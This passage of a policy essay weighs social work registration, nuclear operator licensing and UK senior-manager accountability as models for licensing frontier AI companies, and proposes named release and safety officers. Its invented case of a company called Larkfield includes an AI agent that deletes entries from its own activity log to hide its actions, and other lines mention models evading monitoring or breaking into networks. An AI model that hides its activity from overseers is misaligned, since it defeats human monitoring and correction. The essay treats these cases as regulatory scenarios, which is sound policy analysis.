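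The estimate is weak evidence about doctors, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extended their results to universally licensed occupations, licensing appeared to do more good than harm. They also assume that bad work harms only the customer. That assumption fits social work poorly, since a council pays for the work and a child may suffer if it is bad. It fits AI even less well, since much of the fear is about harm to people who never used the model.

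*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examines how customers chose workers in more than a million requests on a US website for hiring painters, builders and other home-improvement workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, but customers saw a badge only after the website had checked it, typically about six days later. Customers were no more likely to hire a worker once the badge appeared, though they were noticeably more likely to hire one who had just received a first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of people who had bought such services named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

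The same study compared states with strict and loose requirements. In stricter states, customers received fewer bids for each job and paid higher prices, but they didn't give better ratings or return to the website more often. But a homeowner can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire three years later, and Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss very rare, costly mistakes. Reviews would also be a poor substitute for a social work register, because a father under investigation for abuse can't choose his social worker and may give a bad rating to one who does her job well.

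The NBER paper *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* found that American states reduced deaths among mothers when they began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Such findings are rare. Farronato and colleagues list earlier research on electricians, dentists, accountants and other occupations in which stricter licensing had no effect on quality or made it worse.

### Direct evidence from social work

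There is very little direct evidence that registering social workers has made their clients safer. The most relevant study is about American nursing homes, and John Bowblis and Austin Smith summarised it in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A federal rule requires homes with more than 120 beds to employ at least one full-time qualified social worker, who must be licensed if the state licenses social workers. Homes just above the threshold are otherwise much like homes just below it, so comparing the two groups is almost as good as an experiment.

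The larger homes had about 10 per cent more qualified social workers but hardly any more social services staff in total, because the qualified workers mostly replaced unlicensed ones. Inspectors did not find significantly better care in these homes. Even on the most favourable reading of the statistics, moving 10 per cent of the work to qualified staff would reduce the chance of a citation for poor social services by only 0.2 percentage points.

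That result is fairly convincing for nursing homes but much less informative about child protection, where a social worker may visit a family alone and decide whether a baby can stay. Nursing homes already employ licensed nurses and face regular inspections, which may prevent many of the mistakes an unqualified social worker would otherwise make.

A better test would be difficult to run in England because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unregistered area for comparison. Deaths from abuse are also too rare, and have too many causes, for a simple comparison before and after registration to show much about its effect. In the United States, many states exempt some employers or workers from licensing, which could in principle provide a comparison. *Effects of social work licensure exemptions* (Kim, 2022) reviewed the research and found little evidence for the usual justifications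 for these exemptions, that licensing would duplicate other rules or cause staff shortages.

Registers may protect people despite the lack of evidence. Clients are very likely safer when a regulator removes a social worker who recorded visits to children that never happened. But the case for registration rests mostly on examples and common sense, and nobody knows how many people it has protected.

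### Exam pass rates by race

Differences in pass rates between racial groups are an easily measured drawback of American social work licensing exams. The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), which runs the exams, first published pass rates by race in 2022 (ASWB, 2022). *The Dynamic Landscape of Licensing and Credentialing in Social Work* (Menon, Torres and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results for the Clinical exam.

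| Group | Passed at the first attempt | Passed eventually |
|---|---|---|
| White | 84% | 91% |
| Asian | 72% | Not given |
| Hispanic or Latino | 65% | 77% |
| Black | 45% | 57% |

Age also mattered. About 91 per cent of candidates under 30 eventually passed, compared with 65 per cent of those aged 50 or over.

ASWB and its critics disagree about how much of the racial gap in pass rates is the exam's fault. ASWB's *Pass rates in context* describes research, which ASWB funded, that suggests the gap would narrow significantly if all groups had similar opportunities, colleges and communities. In *Uniquely Biased* (2025), two critics of the exams, DeCarlo and Nienow, point out that ASWB's guidebook used to call the exam "statistically free from race and gender bias", and began to emphasise outside causes only after the figures came out. They argue that looking only at those causes ignores the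 possibility that the exam itself is unfair or invalid.

Both explanations could be partly right. Unequal schooling would produce a gap even if the exam were fair, so the gap alone does not prove that the questions are biased. But an exam that excludes so many people needs good evidence that those who fail would be worse social workers, and Menon and colleagues say there is no clear evidence of a link between passing and competent practice. England's accreditation test for children's social workers also lacked clear evidence of such a link.

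Rhode Island, Illinois, Utah and Colorado have dropped the exam for the first level of master's licence. Menon and colleagues, who favour reform, report that all four states gained licensed social workers and a more diverse workforce, and that Rhode Island had no matching rise in reported ethical violations. The Rhode Island finding is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, since many violations go unreported and others are reported only years later.

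Choi and Handy's *Social Closure in Social Work* (2025) used census data from 1930 to 2000 and the different dates at which states introduced licensing. It linked licensing to a fall of 2 percentage points in the non-white share of social workers, and the fall grew to 9 points over 40 years. The 9-point figure should be treated with caution, because only California's law was 40 years old by 2000.

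ASWB introduced new exams on 3 August 2026, with fewer questions and more emphasis on applied knowledge, according to *The new Social Work Licensing Exams begin today* (ASWB, 2026). Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the new exams are fairer. Psychotherapy Notes, a critical blog, found in November 2025 that ASWB's latest pass rates were not broken down by race, although ASWB had seemed to promise a breakdown every year.

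### What England's register costs

Social Work England cost £23.2 million to run in the year to March 2025, according to the accounts in Hudson's review for the Department for Education. About half went on its 236 staff, one for every 444 social workers. Fees brought in £10.2 million, an average of about £97 for each person on the register. The government covered the other £13.1 million, more than half of the total.

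Hudson compared the regulator's spending with that of four others, leaving out depreciation and similar accounting charges.

| Regulator | People on the register | Spending | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | 393,357 | £147.1 million | £374 |
| General Optical Council | 34,895 | £12.8 million | £368 |
| Social Work England | 104,857 | £20.1 million | £192 |
| Nursing and Midwifery Council | 853,707 | £126.2 million | £148 |
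| Health and Care Professions Council | 356,104 | £39.0 million | £109 |

The other four rely on fees and receive no government grant. Hudson thought Social Work England was generally efficient, and that it could not do without its grant unless social workers paid much higher fees.

Relying on government money has also caused problems. The original business case underestimated how many cases Social Work England would inherit and how many new complaints it would receive, and the government later added £7.4 million. In December 2022 the regulator asked for more money to deal with its growing backlog of hearings, and offered to make savings and raise fees as part of the plan. The department did not agree. Hudson could not establish why, because nobody could find the documents. The department has since provided an extra £1.7 million for 2025 to 2026 and £5.7 million for 2026 to 2027.

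Social Work England can't build up reserves and must return whatever it doesn't spend. It often learns its budget late, sometimes after the financial year has started. This contributed to underspending in some years, even while social workers waited for hearings. Hudson recommended confirming its funding earlier and providing multi-year grants for particular projects.

### The objection that licences protect incumbents

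Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, drew on that experience to argue against Sam Altman's proposal to license AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler says the licences gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power. The FCC once expected broadcasters to provide a diversity of voices in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got such obligations weakened or removed.

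Wheeler also thought licensing AI would be impractical. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up, because anyone can download and modify an open model. He preferred standards of behaviour for all AI, with a new federal agency to enforce them.

AI licensing need not restrict competition the way radio licensing does. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town without interference, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away. An AI regulator could license every company that met the standard, just as Social Work England doesn't limit the number of social workers it registers. Wheeler's warning about obligations weakening over time is more worrying, since an AI company would have good reason to lobby for an easier test once it had its licence.

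Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing could not confine capable models to approved companies for long, because they expected the cost of training one to keep falling. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market in the meantime, and that if thousands of products depended on a few models, one flaw could affect them all.

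The usual reply is that a high threshold spares small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test, for example, would cover only a handful of companies. A licence costing $20 million a year would be at most 2 per cent of such a company's AI spending. A start-up that spent $5 million adapting an open model would pay nothing.

A licensing threshold answers most of the objection about small firms, but not all of the objection about competition. The companies most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google are those about to cross the threshold, so they would face the new costs just as they were catching up. Losing one of six serious competitors would matter far more than losing one of a hundred thousand social workers. A threshold also doesn't deal with pirate AI. It can delay the spread of dangerous abilities only until somebody releases an open model that has them.

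### Whether a regulator could do the work

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and others, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. It warns that lawmakers may demand things that nobody knows how to do, and that aims such as safety, accuracy and privacy can conflict. Licensing is much harder than registration because it requires people who can tell whether a company is safe enough, while a register requires only an office that can keep a list.

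Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that Congress would pay for the experts a regulator would need. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on advanced chips. Both parties supported the controls, yet the agency lacked the money to enforce them properly and used outdated computer systems. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire capable experts, so recruitment is not hopeless.

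Money from the industry could fill the gap. If an AI regulator cost $100 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The companies could afford it, and taxpayers would not have to subsidise some of the richest businesses in the world.

An AI regulator funded by the ten companies risks becoming dependent on them, because it would lose a tenth of its budget if one moved abroad or refused to pay. The English social work regulator loses only about 0.001 per cent of its fee income when one social worker leaves the register. A compulsory charge fixed in law would help, because a company could not threaten to withhold payment over decisions it disliked, though it could still lobby legislators to cut the charge.

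Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribes or threats. Ball explains that it often develops through ordinary contact, especially in technical fields where officials know less than the companies and find it hard not to defer to them. An examiner who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to call its safety tests inadequate. The risk is milder for England's social work regulator, because social workers are numerous, modestly paid and unlikely to offer its staff better jobs.

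Ball also worries that lawyers, doctors and teachers could press a powerful AI regulator to protect their work, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review anything a model produces in their field. This is a good reason to limit the regulator to catastrophic risks and keep it out of disputes about jobs.

### Ball's private certification scheme

Ball would instead let companies choose whether to join. A government commission would license several private organisations to write safety and security standards and check developers against them once a year. A developer that passed would receive a certificate and protection from certain lawsuits.

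The protection would cover tort claims (claims for wrongful harm) arising from a customer's misuse of the model. If a criminal used a certified company's model to steal from a hospital, the hospital could not sue the company for failing to prevent the theft. The company would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escaped during a test and defrauded people.

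Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud. He thinks lawsuits are a bad way to set safety standards, because judges and juries would decide technical matters without expertise, and victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Only about half of what defendants pay in such cases reaches the victims. Private organisations could also compete to find better ways of checking companies, including ways that use AI, and might adopt new methods faster than a government agency would.

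Competition could equally produce lenient standards, since developers would choose their own certifier. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the commission could withdraw the licence of any certifier it found negligent, and every developer that certifier had certified would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

With so few companies at the frontier, the threat may not be credible. Suppose six developers were split evenly between two certifiers. Each certifier would get about a third of its business from each client, and would be reluctant to fail one. The commission might be just as reluctant to close a certifier if that would expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Certifiers would also need to hire from the developers they checked. Ball acknowledges this, and suggests making staff sell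 their shares and limiting how many can come from the industry.

The incentive to join is also uncertain. A company might not bother with the audits if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, because protection from those claims would be worth little. The protection is valuable if courts often hold developers responsible, but then victims lose claims they would have won. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, perhaps those below $500 million, or let victims sue if they can show that the developer did not take reasonable care. He accepts that weaker protection might persuade fewer companies to join.

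Lawsuits deter companies least in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A developer whose model had a small chance of causing trillions of dollars in damage would have little more to fear from the courts than if the damage were only enough to bankrupt it. Under Ball's scheme, that developer could decline certification, accept the ordinary legal risks and release the model anyway.

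## A design that licenses companies and names responsible people

A developer could decline to join Ball's private certification scheme, but a compulsory licence would remove that choice. The most workable version would license the company and make a few named people responsible for its most important decisions. Regulators already do both in American nuclear power and British finance.

### Control-room operators in nuclear power

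The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each US nuclear power plant and the people who operate its controls. An operator's licence covers one plant. It lasts six years but ends as soon as she leaves her employer, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

To stay active, she must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If she falls short, she needs 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before she can work alone again. England's social work register has no such rule, so a social worker who has not seen a client for three years can still renew.

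The plant retrains its operators in cycles of no more than two years, with a written exam and a yearly operating test. They practise emergencies at the real controls or in a simulator, some every year, such as a loss of cooling water, and others every two years, such as control rods that will not move. The rules focus on whether the operator can bring the reactor under control, and set no total number of training hours.

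The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to examine every reactor operator itself during the six-year licence. Its *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended that requirement, and the NRC now relies mainly on programmes that the plants run with its approval, though it can still inspect their exams or set its own. Relying on the plants is reasonable when a simulator closely reproduces the plant, but AI companies have nothing as good for simulating what a new model might do.

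It is hard to measure how much safety personal licences add, because every US power plant has had licensed operators. But the NRC now allows an exception under optional rules for new reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. A plant whose design needs no human action to limit an accident can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A personal licence is therefore most useful where one person's decision can prevent a disaster. In an AI company, this would apply to the people who approve a release or protect the model, and to very few of the engineers.

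### Senior managers in British finance

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which few senior bankers had been held personally responsible. A parliamentary commission had complained that these bankers avoided personal blame by pointing to collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime now covers most financial firms.

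A UK financial firm needs authorisation to operate, and its most senior managers need approval too. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, describes how this works in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It shares the job of approving senior managers with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Each manager has a written statement of her responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business she is responsible for. Before hiring her, the firm must ask her employers of the past six years about her conduct. The firm itself certifies every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

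The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and interviewed about 5 per cent of candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone, although firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some of them probably to avoid a refusal. Approval is now fairly quick. According to the FCA's latest quarterly figures, published in April 2026, the FCA decided 94.7 per cent of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98 per cent.

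In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA itself advised treating these results with caution, since firms may hesitate to criticise their regulator's scheme. In a separate survey of bank employees, the share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Australia introduced a similar regime, and *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, a study of 15 organisations there, found that executives felt more accountable and managed risks more diligently.

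Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more careful decisions and better records, while others complained of managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk. The trade body UK Finance also found more caution at the top of banks but less evidence of change lower down, according to Mondaq. These findings suggest that naming a person as responsible makes them pay attention, but most of the evidence is what people say they do, and none of it shows that fewer banks fail.

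Regulators have rarely punished anyone. Sheen reported in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful action in that time. A case in 2024 was only the third success for either regulator under the regime's conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether this showed weak enforcement or successful prevention.

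### The end of yearly certification

The yearly certificates will probably disappear. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers decided to remove them from the statute after most respondents to a consultation supported the change. Firms said they were repeating thousands of assessments a year for little benefit, and several called the certificate a formality.

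On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Firms would still have to check that these staff were competent. The FCA estimates that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year. Firms would notify the regulator of some senior appointments without waiting for approval. The FCA accepts that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could be appointed.

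These changes depend on a bill that was still before Parliament on 4 November, when Salem and Borley supported it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (2026). The regulators hope to finish the rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them in later that year. Until then, firms must keep certifying their staff.

An AI law can avoid this expense by leaving out certification. Approving a few senior people seems to have produced most of the benefit in finance, and even fewer people at a frontier company can decide whether to release a model.

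### The terms of an AI licence

The law would ban a company from training, releasing or running a frontier model without a licence. Running would include use by the company's own staff. The ban would apply to any company that, with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. It would also apply to a smaller company planning a training run above a compute threshold, which the regulator could raise or lower.

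Each company would name four people:

- The chief executive would be responsible for giving the other three enough money, staff and time.
- The head of safety would be responsible for testing models and reporting the results honestly.
- The head of security would be responsible for protecting the models from theft and tampering.
- The release officer would decide whether a model was ready for customers or for wide use inside the company.

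Only the full board could overrule the release officer, and it would have to do so in writing and send a copy to the regulator. With ten companies at the frontier, the regulator would have to approve about 40 people, so it could interview all of them.

| Part of the licence | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | No training, release or running of a frontier model without a licence | New, though New York's filing rule covers similar activities |
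| Holder | The company, with no expiry date | Finance |
| Named people | Four, approved in advance; approval ends when they leave | Finance and nuclear power |
| Entry checks | Security inspection, interviews and six years of references | Finance, plus social work's principle of checking before registration |
| Yearly confirmation | Company details, named people and their responsibilities, on a public register | Social work and finance |
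| Model review | Before large training runs, before release or wide internal use, and after major changes | New to all three systems; closest to aircraft approval |
| Assessed exercises | Two a year, one of them unannounced | Nuclear power |
| Interim suspension | Immediate, with a hearing within five working days | Social work, but much faster |
| Penalties | Scaled to the company's revenue or AI spending, and to a named person's pay | Finance; the offence of deceiving the regulator comes from social work |

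Each named person would sign her own part of the yearly confirmation. Financial regulators have required something similar. MoneyAge's *Barclays Group CEO fined £642k* reports that, after fining Barclays' chief executive £642,430 over his response to an anonymous letter, regulators made the bank report yearly on how it handles whistleblowing, with personal attestations from the managers responsible.

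The regulator would oversee companies mainly by reviewing their models. A company would give 30 days' notice of a large training run, and the regulator could object or set conditions. The company would need written approval to release a model or use it widely internally. The regulator would have 30 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the company could take the application to an independent panel. A new review would be needed once updates had together added 10 per cent to the training of the last approved version. That figure is arbitrary, and the regulator should change it if small amounts of training turn out to matter more than expected.

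The named people would take part in exercises instead of logging hours of learning. These exercises could simulate a theft, for example, or a model evading monitoring. Anyone who performed badly would have to do more training and try again before approving anything. The company could run most exercises itself, as nuclear plants do, but the regulator would set at least one a year until it had good reason to trust the company's own exercises.

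The regulator could immediately suspend a model, a training run or the whole licence, giving written reasons. The suspension would end unless the regulator persuaded the panel to uphold it within five working days. Either side could appeal to a court, which would have 14 days to decide. An outside body like the Professional Standards Authority could also appeal if it thought the panel had been too lenient.

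For each day of unlicensed or suspended activity, a company would pay its average daily revenue or AI spending, whichever was greater. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay at least $185 million a day, compared with New York's $1,000. The penalty for a late yearly confirmation would be a hundredth as much, because lateness is usually an oversight. If a company was willing to pay the penalty, the regulator could also ask a court to stop it.

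### Twenty-four months at an invented company

Larkfield is an invented AI company that spends $8 million a day on AI and takes in $4 million a day from customers. It applies for a licence in month 1. Inspectors find that 11 former contractors can still open the storage holding its models, and Larkfield removes their access. The regulator also refuses to approve the proposed release officer because she reports to the head of sales. Larkfield changes her reporting line to the board and receives its licence at the end of month 3.

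In month 5, Larkfield gives notice of a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The regulator allows it on condition that Larkfield tests the model halfway through. That test, in month 8, shows that the unfinished model can break into a practice network that the previous model could never get into. Larkfield has to move the model to better-protected storage before training continues, and the move takes nine days.

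The safety head resigns in month 10, two weeks before the planned release, and her deputy takes over temporarily. Larkfield follows the timetable used in finance, where a firm must report a senior manager's departure within seven working days and, under changes the FCA (2026) made in April, has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement.

Under the AI licence, the regulator also interviews the person leaving. She explains that the chief executive cut the final safety tests from six weeks to three. The regulator asks for the company's records, which support her account, and will not approve the release until Larkfield has run the full tests. Meanwhile, the deputy must pass an exercise before he can approve anything. In his first attempt, he tells the chief executive about a simulated theft but forgets to tell the regulator. He passes on his second attempt. The model comes out in month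 12, nearly two months late.

A company in Larkfield's position would hate that delay, especially one trying to catch up with a larger competitor. Larkfield could have avoided part of the delay by having a deputy take the exercises earlier. The rest was the time needed to run tests that its own safety head had thought necessary.

The yearly confirmation in month 15 takes an afternoon. On a Friday in month 17, staff find that an AI agent using the new model inside the company has been deleting entries from its own activity log for nine days. Larkfield reports this on Sunday, within the 72-hour limit. On Monday morning the regulator suspends the model for staff and customers.

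Larkfield contests the suspension, arguing that the customers' version has no access to the company's logs and that the company is losing all its revenue. The panel hears the case the following Monday and largely agrees. Customers get the model back with extra monitoring, but Larkfield's staff can't use it until the company has fixed the logs and passed another exercise, which it does in month 19.

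The regulator's order was therefore too broad, a serious mistake that cost Larkfield $28 million over seven days without customers. But on Monday morning the regulator had only a two-page report about a model that had hidden its activity, and it could not yet tell whether customers were at risk. A hearing after two days would have reduced the loss, though the panel might not have had enough evidence by then to separate the two versions.

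Investigators then look at who was responsible. In month 14, the head of security had asked in writing for the logs to go on a separate system that the agent could not change. The chief executive had postponed the work to save $3 million. The regulator fines the company and the chief executive but takes no action against the head of security.

In month 21, a sixth small update takes the extra training past 10 per cent, so Larkfield needs another review even though it considered each update minor. By the end of month 24, the regulator has dealt with the company on eight matters. Under a simple two-year licence, the regulator might have checked Larkfield only at the beginning and the end.

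### Whether named people would become scapegoats

The written request in month 14 helps protect the head of security. If she had raised the problem only in conversation, the chief executive could have denied hearing about it, and the regulator might have blamed her.

A case in British finance shows the difficulty. TSB, a bank, botched the transfer of its customers' data to a new computer system. The PRA fined TSB's former technology chief, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a discount for settling. The starting figure was 15 per cent of his relevant income, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Another law firm, Birketts, noted that the failings came mainly from a supplier that the financial regulators did not supervise. Overseeing that supplier was part of Abarca's job, so he was not simply punished for another company's mistakes. TSB itself paid £48.7 million, nearly 600 times as much.

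The AI licence would offer more protection by always naming the chief executive and penalising the company too. A named person would be liable only for matters within her written responsibilities, and only if she had failed to take reasonable steps. A prompt written warning would count in her favour. Without this rule, a safety head who feared a penalty might avoid writing down her doubts, and the regulator would lose its best evidence.

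This partly answers the objection, because nobody has settled what reasonable steps are for a very capable model. Even in finance, the 2024 case was only the second about what counts as reasonable steps. After a disaster, a panel may think a test was obviously necessary even though no expert had suggested it beforehand.

Some good candidates may also refuse the jobs. Several firms told the UK government that personal accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly the United States. Hickman and Brener's interviewees, however, generally saw little effect on recruitment. AI safety specialists have plenty of other work to choose from, so the effect could be larger for them.

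### Whether developers would move abroad

Larkfield could move its training to a country with no licensing law. It would still need a licence to sell the finished model in its original market, and the regulator could refuse one if it lacked reliable information about how Larkfield had trained the model. The company would gain little from moving unless it was prepared to lose its customers in that market.

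The threat is much stronger in the United States than in Britain, because the United States has most of the leading developers and a huge market. If Britain acted alone, a company might not offer its best model there. British users would lose a useful product, and the model would be just as likely to escape or be stolen elsewhere. A licence also gives a country no control over a company that develops models abroad for its own use or publishes them there for anyone to download.

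Other countries might eventually adopt similar rules. Ireland, Australia and Singapore have introduced their own versions of Britain's finance regime, as Hickman and Brener describe. But they did so over several years, after a global banking crisis, and Singapore's version has no formal enforcement. Until the main AI countries agree on something stronger, the design can discourage relocation but cannot prevent it.

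### Whether the regulator would have the expertise

Hickman and Brener's interviewees criticised the FCA for having too few staff, too little expertise and rapid turnover. The FCA regulates a very old industry with a large supply of accountants and lawyers, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge models that their own developers do not fully understand.

The regulator would at least have few companies to deal with. Suppose ten companies each produced four models a year that needed review, and a team of eight specialists could review eight models a year. It would need five teams, or 40 specialists, plus people for inspections, exercises and investigations. Keeping them would probably be harder than hiring them, because the companies they examined could offer much higher pay.

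AI could take over some of the checking. The FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. A regulator of AI developers would have to be careful about whose model it used, because a developer's model might be a poor judge of its own successor. It could compare the results from several companies' models, but if they all missed the same danger, a human specialist would still have to find it.

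Even a competent regulator may lose its powers over time. Britain introduced its finance regime after a crisis, and ten years later the government and regulators want to halve the burden it places on firms. In July 2026, the NRC proposed its largest overhaul of plant licensing in decades, and its chairman said the existing rules "have not kept pace with new technologies". Some of these changes are sensible, as the yearly certificates show. But an AI licensing law might have to survive the same pressure without any disaster to remind legislators why they passed it.

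The best protection is probably for the statute to set out the four roles, the approval of releases and the power to suspend, and for the regulator to set the tests and thresholds. Companies could then persuade the regulator to replace an outdated test, but only the legislature could abolish the role of release officer.
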